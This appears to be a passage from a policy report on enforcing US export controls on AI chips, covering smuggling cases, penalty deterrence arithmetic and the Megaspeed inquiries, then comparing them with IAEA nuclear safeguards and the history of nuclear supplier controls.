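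Criminal cases require more evidence, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. They can do this when they have messages, false documents or a cooperating participant, as in the Super Micro case. They can sometimes build such a case against a company too. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university through front companies. But a company whose salespeople asked too few questions has usually committed no crime, and without evidence of what they noticed, there may be no civil violation either.

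In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that many exporters "are not conducting adequate due diligence" and have little incentive to do so. It blamed low limits on civil penalties, the difficulty of proving crimes and a lack of enforcement staff. The committee wants Congress to raise the penalties. It also wants chief executives to certify personally that high-risk licence applications are accurate, and to be liable for knowingly or recklessly false statements. Certification would make it harder for a large company to say that nobody senior knew, but only for sales that need a licence.

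### When smuggling pays

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment. In its simplest form, a violation pays when

gain > chance of punishment × penalty.

The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $10 million and sells them in China for $15 million. The gain is $5 million before expenses, and the maximum penalty is $30 million. The smuggler breaks even if the chance of paying that penalty is 5 ÷ 30, or about 17 per cent.

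| Chance of punishment | Expected penalty at the maximum | Average result | Average result at half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5 million | +$3.5 million | +$4.25 million |
| 10% | $3 million | +$2 million | +$3.5 million |
| 25% | $7.5 million | −$2.5 million | +$1.25 million |
| 50% | $15 million | −$10 million | −$2.5 million |

At the mark-up of about 30 per cent that Grunewald and Fist found typical, the break-even chance drops to 11.5 per cent. If the government always imposed and collected the maximum penalty, the break-even chance would never exceed 50 per cent however much buyers were willing to pay, because the penalty grows with the price.

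The model differs most from real cases on that proviso. Epoch AI's median estimate is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, but this includes cases that only a journalist or researcher noticed. If officials punish half of the detected cases and collect the money in half of those, the chance that a smuggler is fined and the money is collected is about 6 per cent, and the smuggler in the example keeps more than $3 million on average. Both halves are guesses, but either step can fail. One of the three people charged in March 2026 in the Super Micro case is still at large, and a front company with an empty bank account can ignore a fine of any size.

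The threat of prison can deter people whom prosecutors can reach. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. The maximum criminal fine of $1 million is small next to a deal of this size, but courts can also order offenders to forfeit their proceeds. Somebody with a family and a house in California may well decide that even a 5 per cent risk is too high. A broker who lives in China and never travels may not worry about an American prison sentence, and a buyer acting for a military institute may not need a profit.

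The model also treats each deal separately. If each shipment has a 5 per cent risk of being caught, a smuggler who sends twenty has about a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one, and a single seizure can expose all the earlier shipments. This favours short-lived companies that make a few large deals and disappear. Smugglers also don't know the real odds and may judge them from cases they have heard about, so a well-publicised prosecution can deter people even if the detection rate hasn't changed.

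David Peters, the official in charge of export enforcement, has said that the financial penalties in the law "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The legal limits on penalties can matter for a large manufacturer. According to Kharon, Applied Materials had worried that waiting for a licence would put $1 billion of business a year at risk, and BIS could fine it at most $252 million for what it shipped. In the table, doubling the penalty deters a smuggler as much as doubling the chance of punishment, but only because the model assumes that the smuggler pays. Doubling a penalty that a front company never pays has no effect, while catching more smugglers can also lead to seizures and prison sentences.

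### Beyond American reach

US export law applies to controlled chips wherever they go, but American agents can't search a warehouse in Johor or arrest a dealer in Shenzhen. BIS can fine a foreign reseller or cut it off from American goods. Prosecutors can charge its owners, but must then wait for them to travel to a country that will extradite them. In China, where reselling these chips is legal, the police have no reason to help.

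The Chinese government also makes inspections difficult. A bipartisan House letter quoted by the Select Committee says that verification visits in China need official permission in advance, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by Chinese security staff. A warehouse owner with that much notice could move a good deal of equipment. Suppliers that check on their own customers could, until recently, insist that a Chinese distributor name its end users. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon expects this to become harder, because the Chinese government has told businesses to disregard certain US sanctions and has given more prominence to its law against complying with foreign sanctions.

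Enforcement abroad depends on local law. In February 2025, Singapore's police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over servers allegedly diverted to China through a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so prosecutors charged three of the nine with fraud for allegedly deceiving suppliers about the end user. A fraud charge works well if a local company lied to a supplier, but it may not work if the supplier's own executive knew the truth.

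The Megaspeed case shows how differently two legal systems can treat one company. American and Singaporean officials visited it together in June 2025. Singapore's police found no offence, but warned its chief executive and barred the executive from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations in Singapore continue. American prosecutors now allege that people acting on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers diverted servers to China. Both positions may be correct under each country's law. Governments in the region also want the data centres and the trade, and a country that polices the resale of American chips takes on the burden of a policy it did not choose.

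### The rule on affiliates

The US government has also suspended the Affiliates Rule, which in September 2025 extended the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed parties. Before the rule, BIS had to find each subsidiary and add it to the list, and by then the owner could have set up a new one. The rule shifted this work to sellers, who had to find out who owned their customers.

The rule lasted about six weeks. BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of a truce in which the Chinese government paused its restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. When President Trump and Xi Jinping met in 2026, they did not discuss chip controls further. Kharon took this to mean that a decision on the rule would wait until their next meeting. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and gave no reason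 in its notice. A short extension keeps the rule available for use in negotiations, but the suspension as a whole gives listed companies more than a year to rearrange their purchasing.

The trade can reasonably be defended. A prolonged shortage of rare earths could have stopped American factories, and the suspension matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because companies with a Chinese parent already need a licence to receive powerful chips anywhere outside the United States, whether or not the parent is on the list. The suspended rule would do more to restrict chipmaking equipment and weaker chips. It would also have run into the difficulty Nvidia had with Megaspeed, because a duty to check ownership achieves little if the owners are well hidden.

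The damage to enforcement in general may be greater. A compliance department that built a system for tracing ownership in October 2025 had no legal need for much of it by mid-November, and its managers will probably be slower to spend money on the next rule. CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026) argues that the government should keep prosecutions out of trade negotiations and not drop charges in return for concessions. The Select Committee wants Congress to write the rule on affiliates into law, which would mean the Commerce Department could no longer decide to suspend it.

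### The inquiries into the Megaspeed case

Since November 2026, members of both parties have been asking whether the Commerce Department held back in the Megaspeed investigation. They began asking after press reports that US intelligence officials regarded a Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a New York Times account, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission. The Justice Department later took over the case at its own request.

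On 11 November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons asked the administration to preserve its records. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they say the inquiry was reportedly "altered" after Nvidia's contacts with Commerce. The next day, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees began a wider investigation. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they allege that Commerce approved chip sales to Chinese firms with military ties, including "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. If they are right, BIS missed this even though the buyers had applied for its permission and a visit or a few phone calls could have revealed it.

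House Democrats then asked whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation and set a deadline of 1 December for documents, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee also requested briefings from Nvidia and the Commerce Department, and Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the department. Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony*, reports that some lawmakers have suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick, who is due to testify on 17 December.

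The administration says that the system worked. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 16 November, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed that June, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments add that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump. A Commerce spokesperson has said that the department acted "strictly by the book", and the White House says that Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick.

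The indictment of 8 December supports part of this answer, because it shows that the Justice Department had not buried the case. It doesn't settle whether Nvidia's contacts slowed the investigation. The joint statement mentions no contact with Nvidia apart from the request for records. Its timeline also leaves at least four months between the opening of the investigation and that request, during which Megaspeed kept buying. An overworked office could easily take that long, and so could one reluctant to offend Nvidia. The records Congress has requested may show which explanation is right.

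### More money or a stricter law

Kessler told Congress that the problem now is limited resources. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, also recommends more funding for BIS but emphasises the law more. It notes that Chinese companies operating in the United States can buy the most advanced chips without a licence and calls for stronger due-diligence duties.

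The known cases give some support both to stricter duties on sellers and to stronger government enforcement. Hao Global needed no licence to buy chips inside the United States, so extra licensing officers would have had no application to review. A rule requiring the seller to establish why a long-inactive company wanted so many chips could have stopped the purchase. Megaspeed had been under investigation since 2024, but its lack of revenue and unclear ownership did not seriously concern Nvidia's reviewers. A stricter duty might have forced Nvidia to address these problems earlier. In the Super Micro case, however, the company's compliance staff placed holds and carried out audits, and the government inspected the site. The alleged conspirators planned for these checks, so a legal duty to perform them would have changed little. Better-trained inspectors who switched on the machines might have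 done more.

The deterrence model helps to compare the two remedies, a larger enforcement budget and liability without proof of knowledge. Suppose a server maker earns 10 per cent on a $15 million order and could learn, with some effort, that the buyer intends to divert it. Finding out would mean losing the order and its $1.5 million profit. Suppose also that a quarter of diversions are detected, but officials can prove the seller's knowledge in only a tenth of those. The chance of a penalty is then 2.5 per cent. Even at the maximum penalty of $30 million, the expected penalty is $750,000, so the company would make more by not looking. If a larger budget doubled the detection rate, the expected penalty would only match the lost profit. If the law instead made the seller liable for every detected diversion, the expected penalty would be $7.5 million at the present rate of detection.

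The result depends on the assumption that a seller's knowledge is hard to prove, which fits the long resale chains but not a case with incriminating messages. Strict liability would also punish sellers deceived by a competent fraud, and large companies might respond by refusing all small customers in Malaysia or Singapore. A milder rule could make sellers liable only if they had skipped specified checks, such as confirming the source of a buyer's money. Officials would then need to prove only that the seller had skipped a check, which is much easier than proving what its staff knew.

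On this evidence, a lack of money explains the slow pace of investigations better than it explains why the sales went through. BIS still needs people to find diversions and examine sellers' records, or a new duty will produce only paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that even the full $450 million would not close the agency's resource gap, and that the most practical checks depend on private companies to do much of the work. Those companies have little reason to do it well, because the law penalises them mainly for violations they can be shown to have known about.

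## How nuclear material is counted and inspected

Chip sellers check their customers mostly by reading documents the customers supply. Nuclear inspectors also start with a declaration from the party they are checking, but they then weigh the material, analyse samples and install their own seals and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, has carried out such inspections since 1962. It has counted declared material fairly well, but its worst failures involved undeclared sites.

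### The bargain behind the inspections

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, divides its members into two groups. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, may keep their weapons. They promise not to help other countries get any and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to use civilian nuclear energy and to trade in the technology. They must also let the IAEA check that they are keeping their promise, through inspections, records and measurements known as safeguards.

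Each of these countries signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only specified items there. The five weapon states voluntarily open some civilian plants to inspection. They offered this during the treaty negotiations because other governments feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

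*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains why inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and civilian industry handles material that is close to weapon-usable. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, can also enrich it for weapons. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. Both elements are fairly rare and give off radiation, so they are easier to track than most goods.

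### How much is too much, and how soon

The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of safeguards terms, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses during manufacture. The glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
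|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Conversion times matter because a discovery is useful only if governments still have time to react. Inspectors plan their visits around this principle, called timely detection, and typically check a material every month, every three months or once a year. A monthly check could still come too late for metal. Baker also mentions critics who think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the official quantities, and that modern enrichment plants work faster than the inspection schedule assumes.

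### From declaration to conclusion

A government first declares each facility that holds nuclear material and sends the facility's design to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the design with the building during and after construction to check that the layout doesn't make it easy to hide the removal of material. The operator divides the plant into accounting zones, called material balance areas, and records what enters and leaves each one. The government passes these records to the IAEA.

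The records are useful even if they are false, because a detailed lie is harder to keep consistent. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert. The IAEA later concluded that the building had "very likely" been a secret reactor.

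Inspectors then check the records against the material. They count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They have to consider several kinds of cheating. An operator might take a little from each of many containers, borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or replace whole fuel assemblies with dummies, much as the alleged Super Micro conspirators did with servers.

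Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors can assume that the last measurement of its contents still holds and don't have to repeat it. The seals have individual features that are difficult to counterfeit, unlike the serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case. Inspectors protect the cameras in the same way, to keep the operator from altering what they record.

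The host country gets at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections, but the IAEA chooses some of the dates at random. At some plants the operator has to report each delivery and leave it untouched for a set time, so that an inspector who arrives unexpectedly can check it. Host-country officials may accompany the inspectors but may not interfere with their work.

Every year the IAEA reports a conclusion for each state. If the figures don't agree, it asks for an explanation, measures again or requests a special inspection. It can refer a state to the UN Security Council if it can't verify the state's compliance, even without proof that material went into a weapon. Baker finds that in practice it refers only cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations. Member governments then decide what to do. The IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, not much more than BIS's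 enforcement unit received for fiscal 2026.

### Material unaccounted for

At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, the books and the stock never match exactly. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds 585 kg, 15 kg is unaccounted for, almost two significant quantities. Somebody may have taken it, but the scales may also have been slightly off, or some of the plutonium may be stuck in the pipes.

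The IAEA expects a plutonium reprocessing plant to close its annual balance with an uncertainty of about 1 per cent. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, roughly what Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed for, this gives

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg,

or ten significant quantities. The 80 kg is one standard deviation, so even if nobody steals anything, the figure will be more than 80 kg away from zero in about one year out of three. The missing 15 kg in the example therefore means very little.

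Raising the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem. If inspectors investigate only when more than 160 kg seems to be missing, they will have a false alarm in about 2.3 per cent of years when nothing is taken. If somebody takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm that year rises only to 2.9 per cent. A thief would have to take around 290 kg, enough for 36 bombs by the official measure, for the alarm to have a 95 per cent chance of going off.

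One remedy is to close the accounts more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant in each period. If the error stays at 1 per cent of the amount handled, the figures are:

| Accounting period | Plutonium handled | Standard error | An 8 kg loss, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 0.1 |
| Month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 1.2 |
| Week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5.2 |

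With weekly accounts, the sudden loss of 8 kg is obvious. But the table makes detection look easier than it is, because the operator has to measure the material in the tanks and pipes at the end of each week, and the error in that measurement doesn't shrink when the accounting period is shorter. Stopping a plant to take inventory also costs money.

Frequent accounts are much less useful against slow theft. A thief who takes 8 kg over a year removes only two-thirds of a kilogram a month, a tenth of the monthly error. Inspectors can add up the monthly differences and look for a trend. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty over twelve months is only about 23 kg. But if an instrument always reads 1 per cent too high or too low, the errors add up and the total is 80 kg again. Repeating a measurement doesn't reduce this kind of error, so inspectors have to find it by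 testing the instrument on material whose content they already know.

Cameras, seals and radiation detectors help because they don't depend on the plant's plutonium total. They can reveal a theft just by detecting plutonium going through a door where none should pass, or somebody opening a store that should have stayed shut. They can't show how much plutonium is in a tank, and they are no use at an exit that the inspectors don't know about, so the IAEA checks building designs as well as accounts.

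### How many containers to check

Counting is simpler when the material is in sealed containers or fuel assemblies. There should be no material unaccounted for, and any difference points to a mistake or a theft. But a store may hold hundreds of containers, and measuring every one takes time. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of containers and n is the number to check. D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to collect one significant quantity, and β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing the theft.

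If inspectors check a random fraction n/N of the containers, they miss any given empty container with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and they miss all D empty containers with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Take a store of 200 cans that each contain 2 kg of plutonium. A thief needs four cans for 8 kg. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the theft, β is 0.1 and

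n = 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 87.5,

so inspectors check 88 cans. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes 106 cans. Baker gives 90 to 95 per cent as the IAEA's standard for the most sensitive material.

The thief could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. D is then 80, and inspectors need to check only six cans to have a 90 per cent chance of choosing one that is short. But they have to measure those six precisely enough to notice that 5 per cent is missing. An empty can is easier to detect, usually with a quick radiation reading. Inspectors therefore make rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a few. They have to choose the containers at random, because an operator who knows which ones will be checked could steal from the others. The formula isn't specific to plutonium, so it could also be used for chips.

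### Iraq's secret sites

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and allowed inspections of its declared sites. It also built secret facilities for making weapon material, and by the early 1990s it had come close to building a bomb. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept inspectors with much wider powers.

Most of the programme's work took place away from the declared sites, so better scales or more frequent accounts at those sites would not have exposed it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel. That plan could have tested timely detection, but the war stopped the work before Iraq had extracted any uranium.

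The agreement legally covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, declared or not, but the IAEA had few ways to look for undeclared material. Baker reports several explanations from experts, who offer little evidence for them. The governments that negotiated the standard agreement around 1970 may have expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, or thought few countries could build a complete set of them. Many also saw inspections as a threat to their sovereignty and would have refused inspectors who arrived unannounced.

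Iran, Libya and Syria, like Iraq, built secret facilities while under comprehensive agreements, and the IAEA did not notice them at the time.

### North Korea's false declaration

North Korea's agreement with the IAEA came into force in 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. The IAEA took samples, and its first inspections showed that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

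The inspectors reached this result without finding the missing plutonium. One isotope in plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up. The amount of americium in a sample therefore shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to several reprocessing operations over a few years instead of one.

The IAEA asked to visit two sites where it suspected that North Korea had stored waste from the undeclared operations. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council. Years of negotiations followed, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had been warned through safeguards more than a decade before the test, but they did not manage to stop the programme.

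North Korea gave inspectors access to material whose composition contradicted the country's own account, but inspectors in Iraq had no such material to measure. Physical evidence of this kind is hard to fake, but inspectors can collect it only if they have access to the building where it is.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq, the IAEA's member governments agreed that it should also check whether declarations were complete. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its comprehensive agreement. The protocol makes two main changes:

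- The state has to declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site.
- Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. They often wipe surfaces with a cloth, because processing uranium or plutonium leaves tiny particles that are difficult to clean up completely.

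At places not on the state's list, however, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples. A government may also say that it cannot give access to a location, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA nearby or by other means.

The protocol also doesn't specify where inspectors should look. Baker concludes that the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret plants, and that inspectors learn of suspicious sites mainly from national intelligence agencies, which share information voluntarily and inconsistently. But the IAEA is more credible than a single government's spies, so other countries are more likely to believe an accusation when inspectors find uranium particles at a site that an intelligence agency pointed out.

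Adopting an additional protocol is voluntary. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had one in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of the other 45 had little or no nuclear industry. The exceptions included Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency, as well as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it for some years, but never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021.

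Once a country has a protocol in force, the IAEA must still finish a broad evaluation and find no sign of undeclared activity before it concludes that all of the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. According to a more recent EU statement, 75 states have this conclusion, and evaluations continue for another 63. For states without a protocol, the IAEA vouches only for the material they have declared.

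### How good the record is

Baker compared how well different systems for verifying nuclear agreements had detected violations. The strongest system of each type had no known major failure:

| Type of agreement | Strongest system | Known test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Found undeclared nuclear activities in Iran |
| US–Russian arms limits | Declarations, on-site inspections and satellites | The US accused Russia of developing a banned missile |
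| Bans on nuclear tests | A worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations | Detected all six of North Korea's known tests |

Weaker earlier systems failed, especially comprehensive safeguards agreements without an Additional Protocol. The clean record of the later systems is encouraging because it suggests that governments learned from those failures. But a system can also have a clean record because it has rarely been tested or because its failures are unknown, and both problems affect the Additional Protocol more than the other systems.

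Baker calls the protocol nearly untested. Iran is the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying it. Even if the protocol detected only half of all secret programmes, it would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one case. Joining is also voluntary, and most states that join don't want nuclear weapons.

The one success also does not show that the protocol can expose a secret programme in time to stop it. Inspectors found the uranium particles between 2018 and 2021, after governments had tipped them off about at least some of the sites. Baker did not know how old the activities were. The IAEA's later report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), links three undeclared locations to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. If the particles came from that programme, inspectors found them some fifteen years after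 it ended. The finds do show that uranium traces last a long time and that sampling works.

Nobody can count the nuclear weapons programmes that stayed secret. Baker acknowledges this but gives two reasons to think there are few: a state that builds a bomb usually wants its enemies to know, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason applies only to states that finish a weapon, since a state that stops halfway and wants to keep the option open has good reason to stay quiet. Even Israel and South Africa, which built bombs, did not announce them promptly.

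The older system shows that failures can stay hidden for years. In early 1990, comprehensive agreements had been in use for almost two decades, and someone applying Baker's test to public information would have found few failures or none. Iraq's programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Additional Protocol is now almost thirty years old, so its clean record is longer than its predecessor's was in early 1990, but not by much.

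The evidence is strongest for the sensor network, because North Korea announced its tests and outsiders could compare the detections with an independent list. The evidence is also fairly good for safeguards at declared sites. Baker found that in about fifty years no state had tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb built secret plants despite the trouble and expense, which suggests they expected inspectors to notice if they used the declared ones. The evidence that anyone can reliably find secret plants is much weaker.

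### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. On 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). This uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but as of mid-November 2026 they had not been able to verify it for 17 months.

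IAEA inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Accounts of access elsewhere in Iran differ. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station since June 2025, most recently in September 2026. But the IAEA's director general told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA (2025)). Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow, and that it can't discuss them while the United States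 threatens further attacks.

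## How nuclear suppliers were deceived, and what they changed

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs specialised equipment as well as uranium or plutonium. Inspectors count nuclear material at declared sites, but equipment can cross borders as ordinary industrial goods before there is any material to count. Supplier countries therefore license equipment exports, much as the United States licenses exports of AI chips. Since the 1970s, buyers have repeatedly found goods, middlemen or countries that the rules didn't cover, and suppliers have usually closed each gap only after a weapons programme had used it.

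### The trigger list

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members sell equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use to countries without nuclear weapons only if inspectors can check the material the equipment processes or produces. The treaty doesn't list any such equipment. Between 1971 and 1974, 15 supplier states met in Vienna to agree on what the phrase meant, according to a United Nations conference paper (2015). Their group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its Swiss chairman.

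In 1974 the committee published its trigger list, so called because exporting anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The buyer had to promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosion, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same conditions on anyone it resold the item to, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* explains. The committee acted more to fix vague drafting than to respond to a particular deception. But the committee's authority came from the treaty, and France, a major exporter that had not signed it, stayed out.

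### India's test

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the deal before the IAEA existed (Stewart, 2025, *Finally a functional regime*). The US government responded by inviting the main suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, to private talks in London. These countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

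By 1977 the group had 15 members and a set of guidelines, which it published in 1978. The guidelines covered sales to any country without nuclear weapons, whether or not it had joined the treaty. Members also promised restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

The US, Britain and Canada wanted to go further and sell only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities, not just of the imported items. France refused. The group also postponed serious discussion of dual-use goods, which British officials called the "grey area". After September 1977, the full group did not meet for more than thirteen years.

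Stewart blames the French refusal and the Carter administration's decision to focus on plutonium separation. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, instead blames the commercial interests of some suppliers. Strulak chaired the group's 1992 meeting and had attended the earlier ones. Stewart relies largely on British government archives, which can't rule out a commercial motive because diplomats seldom admit to one in writing.

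The long pause soon proved harmful. By 1976, British officials suspected that Pakistan was buying inverters, electrical devices also found in lifts, to enrich uranium. Inverters weren't on the trigger list. One official said that treating every order as suspicious would badly hurt British exporters, but accepting any reasonable explanation would let some goods reach a weapons programme. Britain decided to control inverters in October 1978 and then had to approach 11 other governments separately. Pakistan had working centrifuges by the end of that year.

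### Iraq's purchases

The group met again in March 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, Iraq had avoided the controls by buying dual-use goods that the guidelines didn't cover and using them to build equipment that was on the trigger list.

In April 1992 the 27 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control about 65 kinds of dual-use equipment, materials and technology. A supplier must refuse to sell them if they are for nuclear explosives or an uninspected nuclear plant, or if the risk of diversion is unacceptable. Members also agreed to require inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities before any significant new nuclear export. France had dropped its objection to this requirement, and it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that August.

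Members now notify one another when they refuse a licence, because a buyer can otherwise take the same order to another country. The first notices circulated slowly, so the group introduced a computer system to share them.

The official who led the work on the dual-use list later said that the problem seen in Iraq was an old one, and that the war had provided the political support to deal with it. Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is still voluntary, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 48 participating governments. In a chapter on the reforms, Stewart argues that they were too limited to address the risks of nuclear-related trade in general. At the time, a private network was already supplying a weapons programme from countries outside the group.

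### A. Q. Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. The three governments and the United States had agreed in 1960 to keep centrifuge designs secret, according to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*. But Khan passed designs to Pakistan in 1974 and returned the next year to run its enrichment programme. He also knew which European companies supplied Urenco, and Pakistan began buying from them.

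Khan later used these contacts to sell as well as buy. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to Iran Watch's *Abdul Qadeer Khan*. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* quotes the IAEA's director general as saying that components "designed in one country could be manufactured in another, shipped through a third". An export officer in any one country would have seen only a small part of the trade.

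According to Mishra (2006), Dubai had been the network's main transshipment centre since the late 1970s, when Khan was still buying for Pakistan. Khan's deputy, the Sri Lankan businessman B. S. A. Tahir, ran SMB Computers, a company there. The Wisconsin Project's *Nukes ‘R’ Us* reports that the White House later called the company a front for the network.

Libya's order was the largest. Dawn cites a Malaysian police report that Khan and Tahir met Libyan representatives in Istanbul in 1997. Libya eventually wanted a complete enrichment plant, and the network turned to Scomi Precision Engineering, a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil-services group, to make many of the parts. The company also made components for cars and the petroleum industry, so it normally produced precision metal parts. Malaysian police cleared the company and recommended that the IAEA investigate several Europeans.

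The factory sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, according to OODA Loop's *Malaysian Company Tied to Nuclear Trade Network*. American intelligence had penetrated the factory and tracked one shipment by satellite. Somebody in Dubai relabelled that shipment "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, according to OODA Loop. On 4 October 2003 the authorities seized five containers from the ship in Taranto, Italy.

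That December Libya gave up its weapons programme and opened its records to inspectors. The records included documents that identified the Malaysian factory and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, bomb plans in plastic bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner.

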